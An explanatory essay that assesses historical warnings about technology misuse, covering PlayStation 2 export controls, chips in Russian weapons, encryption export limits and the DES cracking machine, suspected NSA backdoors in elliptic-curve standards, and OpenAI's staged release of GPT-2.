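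The PlayStation 2 was fast for a toy. Intel expected its best Pentium III to reach only 1,600 MTOPS by the end of 1999. Desktop computers soon caught up, and by December 2000 some reached 6,500 MTOPS, according to a Commerce Department official cited in *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000).

The analysts' example was the Tomahawk, a missile that compares images from its sensor with stored pictures of the terrain and corrects its course when they don't line up. That takes a lot of arithmetic on images, and so does a racing game. But the US Navy had fired Tomahawks with this kind of guidance at Iraq in 1991, using electronics designed in the 1980s. A country copying the method could have managed with a much slower processor than the PlayStation 2's.

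Computing power was also the easy part of a missile guidance system to buy. An engineer would still have needed a suitable sensor, circuits to connect it to the console and to the missile's steering, and new software for a processor that professional game developers found hard to program. The hardware would also have had to survive harsher vibration and temperatures than it would meet in a home. The Los Angeles Times described a different kind of guidance, in which a camera on the missile sends pictures to an operator who steers the missile remotely. That design needs a good radio link but very little onboard computing.

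### Four thousand consoles for Iraq

The earliest known report that Iraq was buying the consoles appeared on the American website WorldNetDaily on 19 December 2000. In *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's*, Farah (2000) wrote that a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the number at up to 4,000. Buyers had supposedly bought them in the United States over the previous two or three months. Unnamed intelligence sources said that Iraq could link 12 to 15 consoles to control a pilotless aircraft, or use linked consoles to calculate missile trajectories and design nuclear weapons. United Nations sanctions banned computer sales to Iraq but, Farah wrote, not game consoles.

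Farah did not publish the secret report, and his dates fit poorly with the console's release. It had been on sale in the United States for less than eight weeks, and supply was so short that a Sony spokeswoman told Krebs anyone claiming to have a large number was "probably pulling your leg". The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* (2000) mocked the story the same day and recalled a scare from the early 1980s, when the Soviet military was supposedly collecting Sinclair ZX81 home computers so it could use their processors to control nuclear missiles.

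However, an informant had told US Customs about a month earlier that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy shops in Detroit, according to Dunne (2000), in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations*. Investigators found that the group had failed to get any PlayStation 2s and had bought 1,400 original PlayStations, a much weaker model from 1994. They could not confirm that any of those went to Iraq, and no one produced better evidence of Iraqi purchases.

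Specialists doubted that the consoles would have helped Iraq. In *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations* (Huffman, 2000), a game reviewer said that nobody could link PlayStation 2s in parallel as sold, and that a powerful computer would calculate trajectories better. A defence consultant who had seen Iraq's missiles during the Gulf War said that they were too inaccurate for better computers to matter. Out-Law cited an unnamed source close to British intelligence as saying that Iraq had no shortage of PCs. If so, the sanctions loophole gave Iraq little advantage. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, which rules out the most alarming use in Farah's article.

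### Consoles that did become supercomputers

Farah's sources were right that engineers could link the consoles. Sony later sold a kit with the Linux operating system, a hard disk and a network adapter. In 2003, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois used the kit to build a scientific cluster of about 70 PlayStation 2s for around $50,000. By Sony's rating, the cluster's peak speed was about 430 billion operations a second. Many scientific programs could not get close to that speed because each console had only 32 megabytes of main memory.

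The US military eventually built a supercomputer from PlayStations. In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory unveiled the Condor Cluster in Rome, New York, built from about 1,760 PlayStation 3s, 168 graphics processors and 84 servers. It cost roughly $2 million, had a peak speed of about 500 trillion operations a second and was intended for work such as processing radar images. The cluster showed that consoles could do useful military computing, which sceptics in 2000 had tended to dismiss. But it isn't evidence that consoles gave anyone a capability they would otherwise have lacked, because the Air Force chose them for their low price and could have bought conventional supercomputers instead.

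Sony had more control over such clusters than any export official did. In April 2010, citing security concerns, it issued a software update that removed the option to run Linux on the PlayStation 3. An updated console could no longer replace a failed one in a cluster.

### Commercial chips in missiles and drones

The more general worry that civilian electronics would end up in weapons has proved far better founded. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, many recovered in Ukraine. It found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most from American companies. Only about 80 were subject to US export controls. Later counts are larger but rely on the Ukrainian government's claims. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched in a single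 night in October 2025 contained more than 100,000 foreign parts.

Most of these parts would have been far below a speed limit. They include memory chips, satellite navigation receivers, voltage converters and microcontrollers, the small processors that run household appliances. Their value is that they are cheap, reliable and sold everywhere. In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told senators of Ukrainian reports that Russian equipment was full of chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators. That detail deserves some of the same suspicion as the Iraq story, because investigators have documented many commercial chips in weapons but published little evidence that anyone took them from kitchen appliances.

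One recent drone comes close to what the analysts described in 2000. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published its examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that carries a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a module sold by the American chip company Nvidia. The service believes that the drone can navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Processing speed does matter for this kind of navigation. Nvidia also designs the module to be built into robots and other machines and supplies software for interpreting camera images, so a weapons engineer who starts with it has much less to build than one who starts with a games console.

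Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have shared a list of the goods they most want to keep from Russia's arms industry. The list identifies goods by customs code, and its top tier consists of ordinary integrated circuits. It describes what weapons makers use better than a limit on computing speed would. Enforcement is still hard, and chips have continued to reach Russia through traders in other countries.

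### Which parts of the claim failed

The warning about the PlayStation 2 was a false alarm. Nobody has publicly documented one being used in a missile. The controls are very unlikely to be the reason, because the ministry relaxed them within days of the first reports and Sony eventually sold more than 160 million consoles. The ministry's share of the error is less certain. If encryption was the main reason for the controls, officials were applying a general rule to a memory card, and most of the claim of danger came from newspapers and their sources.

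The measure, image-processing speed, was the clearest failure. It was a poor guide to whether anyone could build a guidance system, and it would have missed most of the chips later found in Russian weapons. The predicted kind of harm was realistic, but the PlayStation 2 was the wrong product to worry about. It was also realistic to expect a state to rely on foreign chips for its weapons, as Russia's dependence on them shows, though Iraq in 2000 was a poor example if it could get PCs. The warning gave no date, so its timing can't be scored.

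The control would have failed even if the console had been dangerous. Japan's permit applied to shipments leaving Japan, and Sony had permission to supply American shops. US law forbade sending computers above 6 MTOPS to Iraq, and the console almost certainly exceeded that limit, but a toy shop in Detroit had no reason to ask customers where they were taking it.

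## Limiting the strength of encryption

Japan's encryption rule, one of the reported reasons for the PlayStation 2 permit, depended on the length of a key, the secret value used to scramble and unscramble a message. The United States also based its rules on key length throughout the 1990s. American officials warned that long keys would put terrorists and drug traffickers beyond the reach of the police. Their claims about how hard shorter keys were to break were the first to be proved wrong.

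### Why each added bit doubles the search

A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. Adding a bit doubles the number of possible keys, because either a 0 or a 1 can be added to each existing key, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one by one, which is called a brute-force search. At r keys per second, the search takes at most 2ⁿ/r seconds and on average half as long.

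In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine to find keys for the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government had adopted DES, which uses 56-bit keys, in 1977 for unclassified data. The machine tried roughly 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
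| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Key length is a much more exact measure than MTOPS, since it determines how many keys an attacker must try. But it is reliable only for methods that can't be broken faster than by trying every key, and only for comparisons within one family of methods. RSA, a common way of exchanging keys over a network, needs keys of well over a thousand bits because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key.

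Another problem was that no export limit on key length could both protect customers for long and let the government read their messages. To read what foreigners encrypted with American products, the government needed keys short enough for its own machines to search in a useful time. EFF's machine could try every 52-bit key in about 14 hours, and each doubling of speed would let it search keys one bit longer in the same time. Companies and criminals would therefore be able to search the same keys some years after the government could.

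### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, the most advanced encryption in the United States was classified, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, largely controlled encryption policy. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes how academic research and the Data Encryption Standard (DES) ended that near-monopoly. IBM's original design for DES had a 128-bit key, but the final standard had a 56-bit key. Because the NSA had recommended changes to the design, critics suspected it of weakening the encryption. The shorter key did weaken it, but some of the agency's other changes appear to have made DES stronger against an attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

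US law classed encryption products as munitions. In 1996, most products with keys longer than 40 bits still needed a State Department licence for export, and the NSA advised on licensing decisions. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that many companies sold weaker versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets. The weaker versions offered little protection. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, cracked a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations.

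By then anyone with an internet connection could get 128-bit encryption for free. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and someone put a copy online. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology*, this led to a federal investigation into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters also published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. For supercomputers, the lowest workable export limit was the level of performance that foreign buyers could get regardless of the rules. By the same standard, the lowest workable limit for encryption was already 128 bits, but the actual limit was 40.

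Another Berkeley graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help, arguing that source code is speech. A federal district judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of three appeals judges. The Justice Department official Robert Litt had testified that the government wanted to regulate what such software makes a computer do, regardless of any information it might convey to a reader (Litt, 1998, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, and the courts never settled the constitutional question.

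In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even allowing for what the police and intelligence agencies would lose. It recommended that companies be free to export products using 56-bit DES. It also thought the public could debate the policy properly without access to classified information.

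The Clinton administration wanted key recovery instead, a system in which a third party holds a copy of each key and gives it to the police when they have legal authority. The first version, a 1993 telephone chip called Clipper, failed after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it. In December 1996 the government offered to let companies export DES if they agreed to add key recovery within two years. Dozens of companies signed up, but customers had little reason to want a product that gave someone else a copy of their key. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would end nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products, whatever their key length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

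### The case officials made

FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate in July 1997 that all of law enforcement agreed that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism" (Freeh, 1997, *Statement of Louis J. Freeh*). He expected encryption to become "a matter of life and death in many instances".

He could point to real cases. A terrorist planning to blow up 11 American airliners had kept encrypted files on his laptop. A major drug trafficker had used a telephone encryption device to defeat a wiretap, and Russian intelligence had told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt the files he passed to it. Encryption had frustrated 12 FBI intercepts in 1996, up from 5 the year before. The share of the FBI's computer-evidence cases that involved encryption or passwords had risen from 2% to 7% over three years.

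Freeh conceded that key recovery would not stop every criminal from getting strong encryption. His main fear was a communications network with strong encryption built in, which criminals would use without any effort. Litt applied the same reasoning to stored data. As a prosecutor he had used drug dealers' notebooks as evidence, and he expected to lose such evidence once dealers moved to electronic organisers that routinely encrypted everything.

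There was little evidence of actual damage. Denning and Baugh's *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997) described their study of how organised criminals and terrorists used encryption. EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its 1998 book on the DES machine, cites the study as finding no case in which a suspect had gone free because of encrypted files. The police had usually got the text another way, for instance by asking for the key or finding a second copy on the disk. Investigators also managed to read the airliner plotter's files.

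### Official estimates of how hard DES was to break

Some critics thought the FBI should simply buy faster computers. Officials replied that brute force was hopeless, making DES sound much stronger than it was.

At a closed House hearing in June 1997, the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, said that volunteers on the internet had just broken a single message encrypted with DES, which uses a 56-bit key, with 78,000 computers in 96 days. He said the same effort would have taken 7,000 years against a 64-bit key. Eight more bits multiply the work by 256, so the correct figure was about 67 years, and his was roughly a hundred times too high. Litt told the Senate in March 1998 that breaking a message encrypted with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers over four months, and he called the brute-force approach "simply unworkable".

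These estimates all assumed ordinary computers, which are badly suited to trying keys. EFF used about 1,500 custom chips, each with 24 small circuits that did nothing else. A circuit decrypted an eight-character block of the message with one key and checked whether all eight characters looked like ordinary text. If they did, it tried the same key on a second block. Only about one wrong key in 65,000 passed each check, so two checks would cut the 72 quadrillion possible keys to about 17 million, few enough for an ordinary PC to examine.

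In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. It had cost less than $250,000, according to EFF's announcement. Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999).

Specialists weren't surprised. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research had published a design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded an earlier dispute at a workshop in August 1976, before DES was in force. Government standards officials said that a full search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought that special equipment costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. In both decades officials based their estimates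 on the computers they had, although the danger came from a machine that somebody could build.

EFF concluded that the officials were either lying or incompetent, which is too harsh on Litt, at least. He also told the Senate that lengthening a key is much easier than speeding up a computer, and that 128-bit encryption was becoming common. He was right about both, and right that brute force could not solve the FBI's long-term problem. EFF's machine was useless against 128-bit keys. But the same testimony misled anyone relying on DES, which was then part of 466 American products and 281 foreign ones. The government had renewed DES as a federal standard as recently as 1993.

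Machines that could break DES arrived much sooner and cost far less than the official estimates implied. How much harm followed is unknown. There is little public evidence that criminals built such machines, and an intelligence service that had one would have kept it secret.

### Wiretaps, locked phones and "going dark"

The FBI later called its problem "going dark". The best long-running data on it comes from the US courts, which have counted the wiretaps in which police encountered encryption since 2001. For more than a decade the numbers were tiny. Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, pointed out that encryption had not prevented police from recovering evidence in any case in 2010. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012* was the first to include wiretaps that police reported being unable to decipher. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption*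 (2016) found that the problem was shrinking in 2015. It then grew quickly, and U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives the highest share of unreadable wiretaps in the table.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Not deciphered | Share not deciphered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% | Blaze |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 or fewer | 0.1% | U.S. Courts |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 or fewer | Under 0.3% | The Intercept |
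| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14% | U.S. Courts |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% | U.S. Courts |
| 2024 | About 2,280 | 608 | 533 | 23% | U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% | U.S. Courts |

The true share is probably higher. Prosecutors filed no data for 329 of the wiretaps authorised in 2025, and without those the share is 35%. Investigators also avoid wiretaps that they expect to fail. An FBI spokesman quoted by The Washington Times (2016) said that agents recognised when they were likely to meet encryption and did "not waste their time on fruitless endeavors". This may partly explain why the number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025. The latest drop, in 2025, also happened because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of wiretap cases the year before and the Department of Homeland Security's investigations office had lost staff.

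Freeh said in 1997 that the harm had already begun. On wiretaps, he was about twenty years early. Export controls can't explain the delay, because the government had lifted most of them by 2000. He was more accurate about how the harm would come. Criminals had been free to use PGP since 1991, but few seem to have bothered. The increase came after Apple and Google announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default, and after WhatsApp extended automatic encryption to all its users' messages in 2016.

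The courts' annual wiretap figures do not settle whether encryption has devastated the fight against crime, since they do not show how many cases collapsed because police could not read a message. They do suggest that many wiretaps still produce useful evidence. The courts counted 5,633 arrests from wiretaps that ended in 2025, compared with 3,743 in 2012, when there were nearly twice as many wiretaps. The comparison is crude because a few large cases can account for many arrests, and investigators may now save wiretaps for the cases where they work best.

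The FBI's figures for locked phones were much worse. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year, each of them "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim" (quoted in the ABA Journal). The real number was between 1,000 and 2,000, Meyer (2018) reported in May. The FBI blamed programming errors for the overcount. By then it had been using the figure for seven months to argue for a way into encrypted phones. Even a thousand locked phones hinder investigators, but nobody outside the bureau could have checked the larger number.

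Police have also found ways around encryption that officials in the 1990s played down. In 2016 the Justice Department told a court that it needed Apple's help to open the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, then withdrew the request because an outside company had opened it. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and the messages led to more than 6,000 arrests. Freeh was right that serious criminals would pay for strong encryption, but he did not foresee that they would give the police a single target by gathering on one network.

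### Ransomware

Officials barely mentioned ransomware, which became the most damaging criminal use of encryption. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand money for the key. In May 2017 WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In 2021 an attack led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the US east coast to shut it down for several days.

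Officials had described a small version of this. Freeh mentioned a rogue employee who might use a company's encryption key for extortion, and Litt mentioned a disgruntled employee who might encrypt confidential files and leave with the key. Both used the example to argue that businesses should buy products with key recovery. In 1996 the researchers Adam Young and Moti Yung published a much closer forecast, describing a virus that encrypts files so that only its author can restore them.

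A limit on key length would not have prevented ransomware, because the criminals who make it write their own programs using published methods. They also have no reason to deposit a spare key. Officials were right that criminals would use strong encryption to cause serious harm, but they mostly expected a different kind of harm, and their proposed controls would have worked only on people who obeyed them.

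### Weak keys that outlived the rule

The export limits caused harm long after they ended. They had restricted software for secure web connections to RSA keys of at most 512 bits when it dealt with foreign customers. Programmers therefore added a weak mode alongside the strong one, and the browser and server agreed on which to use at the start of each connection. After 2000 nobody needed the weak mode, but many servers still supported it.

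In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on the weak mode. The attacker sits between a browser and a server and changes the browser's opening message to request that mode. The server replies with a 512-bit key, and because of a programming error, several major browsers accepted the key even though they hadn't asked for it. Factoring the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could reuse the result until then. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

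Two months later an overlapping group of researchers announced Logjam, which did the same to Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4% of the sites offering secure connections were vulnerable. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016, exploiting 40-bit export keys and putting about a third of all secure web servers at risk.

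There is no public evidence that criminals used FREAK or Logjam before engineers fixed them, so the known harm is mostly the expense of repairs. The exposure was still large and included American websites, which the rule was never meant to weaken. An official weighing the export limit in 1995 would have counted lost sales and poorer security abroad, but would have struggled to foresee that software would still support the weak mode fifteen years after the rule ended.

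### Two suspected backdoors

Export limits weakened encryption openly. Cryptographers also suspected the NSA of weakening it secretly, by supplying public standards with numbers that only the agency knew how to exploit. Two of these suspicions, both about elliptic curves, have now been tested. An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation and can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding together s copies of a point Q gives a point sQ. Anyone can compute sQ from s and Q, but finding s from Q and sQ is impractical.

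The first suspicion concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of random numbers for making keys, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2006. It used two fixed points, P and Q, with no explanation of how anyone had chosen them. From its secret state s, the generator computed sQ and put out most of that point's first coordinate. It then used the first coordinate of sP as its next state. Suppose that whoever chose the points had picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could see one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and so recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives

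d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which reveals the next state, and with it every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, without saying that anyone actually had d. In 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had planted the weakness, and NIST dropped the generator in 2014. Nobody has published d, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA planted the weakness, but cryptographers treat the matter as settled. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier (2023) refers to the generator as one "that the NSA backdoored". The design also put American systems at risk. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks discovered that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own.

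The second suspicion concerned the curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures and key exchange. The NSA had generated each curve by feeding a starting value, or seed, through a standard scrambling function. The agency supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people feared that it had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The usual innocent explanation was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words.

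That story was wrong too. In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under half an hour (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. For the most widely used curve, P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd candidate became the seed. Valsorda confirmed the result with his own program (2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

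This does not prove that the NSA had no hidden purpose, but it makes one very unlikely. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and Valsorda generously allows the agency a choice among 16 candidates for each. With the resulting 2³⁰ options, the NSA could have expected to find a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion were weak. The attack that critics had proposed needed 2⁷⁰ options. One of those critics was Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the export rules and later designed a rival curve. The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why it skipped the others. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's, though engineers are about to replace both with methods meant to resist quantum computers. Some of those methods are based on the lattice problems that Claude attacked in November 2026.

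Suspicion of the curves was reasonable given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) remarks. The NSA had supplied unexplained numbers in both cases, but the evidence against Dual_EC was stronger. Critics could show exactly how a backdoor in Dual_EC would work, while for the curves they had to assume a weakness that no one had found in 25 years of looking. A rule requiring anyone who proposes a standard to publish a way to reproduce its constants would have distinguished the two cases from the start. The NSA could have met it for the curves with a few lines of code, but for Dual_EC only by giving up the backdoor.

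## Judging misuse from the quality of output: the staged release of GPT-2

Limits on computing speed and key length used quantities that anyone could check. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, withheld a language model called GPT-2 because of how well it wrote. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, so it could continue whatever opening a user typed, sometimes for a page or more. There was no unit for measuring the danger of such a program, so OpenAI and its partners measured how believable its text was, which turned out to be a poor guide to misuse.

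### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, hoped only to limit how many would do so at first, and promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

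The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. A critical article from the time, The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, places it in the media coverage. Some reporters kept to OpenAI's wording, as in TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'*. In November 2019, The Verge's headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* attributed similar wording to OpenAI. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put the phrase in quotation marks and said OpenAI had declared it. The paraphrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of misuse, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubt.

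OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners on misuse and benefits |
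| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more credible than the previous model's |

This became known as staged release, which means publishing weaker versions or giving a few users access before releasing a model more widely. OpenAI's later report describes staged release as the plan from the start. But in its February announcement, OpenAI had promised only a discussion, and MIT Technology Review described the May policy as a revision.

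### What OpenAI and its partners measured

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) draws its evidence on credibility from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. For their first survey, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and picked the most readable of its attempts. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They judged the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

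Hand-picking stories makes a model look better than it is, so the second survey used stories that nobody had selected. Each of three models generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

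The mean scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest of the three models to the largest. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant. On the original four-point questions, the full range is only about 2.7 to 3.0. Some of the stories had obvious errors, and one reader complained of a text in which the United States and North Korea had fought "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". Yet no respondent suggested that a machine had written the story.

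In August, OpenAI wrote that the credibility results made it more cautious about releasing models, but in November it wrote that it was more inclined to release the largest model because that model showed only a small gain over the 774-million-parameter one. Comparing a model with what is already public is sensible, because only the difference is new. But a developer who compares each model only with the one before could reach any level of capability in small steps without finding a reason to stop.

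OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which is less reassuring than it sounds when machines write only a small share of posts. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. It released the full model without a detector that accurate, and advised platforms to rely on other signals as well.

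OpenAI also looked for misuse, sorting possible culprits by skill and resources. It watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there talked about misusing GPT-2 but seemed to understand little about the technology, and OpenAI found no sign that they had written any code for it. The talk had declined by mid-May. These findings are fair evidence about amateurs and spammers but very weak evidence about governments, which do not plan propaganda on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that well-resourced groups were hard to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

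### Two students and $50,000 of computing

Meanwhile, by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. That month two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had experience in language modelling, published a copy of the full-sized model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing, which Google donated, at about $50,000. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model built by academics in Seattle.

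The delay kept any model of this size from the public for about six months, and OpenAI's own version for nine. A well-funded propagandist could have paid $50,000 to train one instead of waiting. Training costs then fell so far that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

### From readable text to changed beliefs

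The fear of machine-written propaganda depends on four steps:

1. The model writes text that readers take for human work.
2. It does so more cheaply than people can.
3. Propagandists adopt it.
4. Their readers change their beliefs.

The credibility surveys tested the first step, and GPT-2 largely passed. The second step was already doubtful. By OpenAI's account, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones. Solaiman and colleagues had difficulty getting consistently convincing messages without much human oversight, and a propagandist who has to read and discard drafts saves less labour. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better a person does a harmful task with a tool than with the means already available. The report described a way to measure uplift by comparing the time and expertise needed to produce text of a given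 quality with and without a model. But OpenAI's surveys compared models with one another and with a newspaper, not with a paid human propagandist.

As far as anyone could see, the third step failed. One likely reason is that writing was not the hard part of an influence campaign. Online platforms catch fake accounts largely by their behaviour, such as how many share an internet address and how fast they post, which better prose does not hide. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring in 2019.

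The fourth step failed in an experiment. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's news stories from human-written ones, but that reading them did little to change views on foreign policy. Propaganda can still do harm without changing anyone's mind. In an article for Brookings, Kreps and McCain observed that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried in 2016 to entrench Americans' existing attitudes. Other campaigns make so much noise that people stop listening.

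### How much text machines write now

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made text cheap to produce. That year a report from the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Several groups have since run large samples of web pages through software that detects AI writing. The marketing company Graphite counted new articles. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled pages of every age for the Pew Research Center. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also covers the web as a whole and corrects for the detector's errors.

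| Source | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite, early 2026 | New English-language articles | 49.9% (mainly AI-written) |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English-language pages of any age | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, August 2026 | All pages a crawler can reach | About one in four |

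The 35% figure in Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* is the least reliable, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods. The two estimates for the whole web differ by more than a factor of two even though both studies used the same detector, so neither should be treated as precise. Europol's 90% was far too high by any of these counts.

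Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while the other two studies find that the AI share of all pages is rising. Both can be true because new pages gradually outnumber the old ones that people wrote.

Much of this text is probably closer to the spam on OpenAI's list than to the fake news, and plenty of it may be harmless. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about one in ten .com pages but only one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. Graphite suspects that the growth in AI articles stopped because they do badly in search results, which would make sense if publishers mostly want search traffic.

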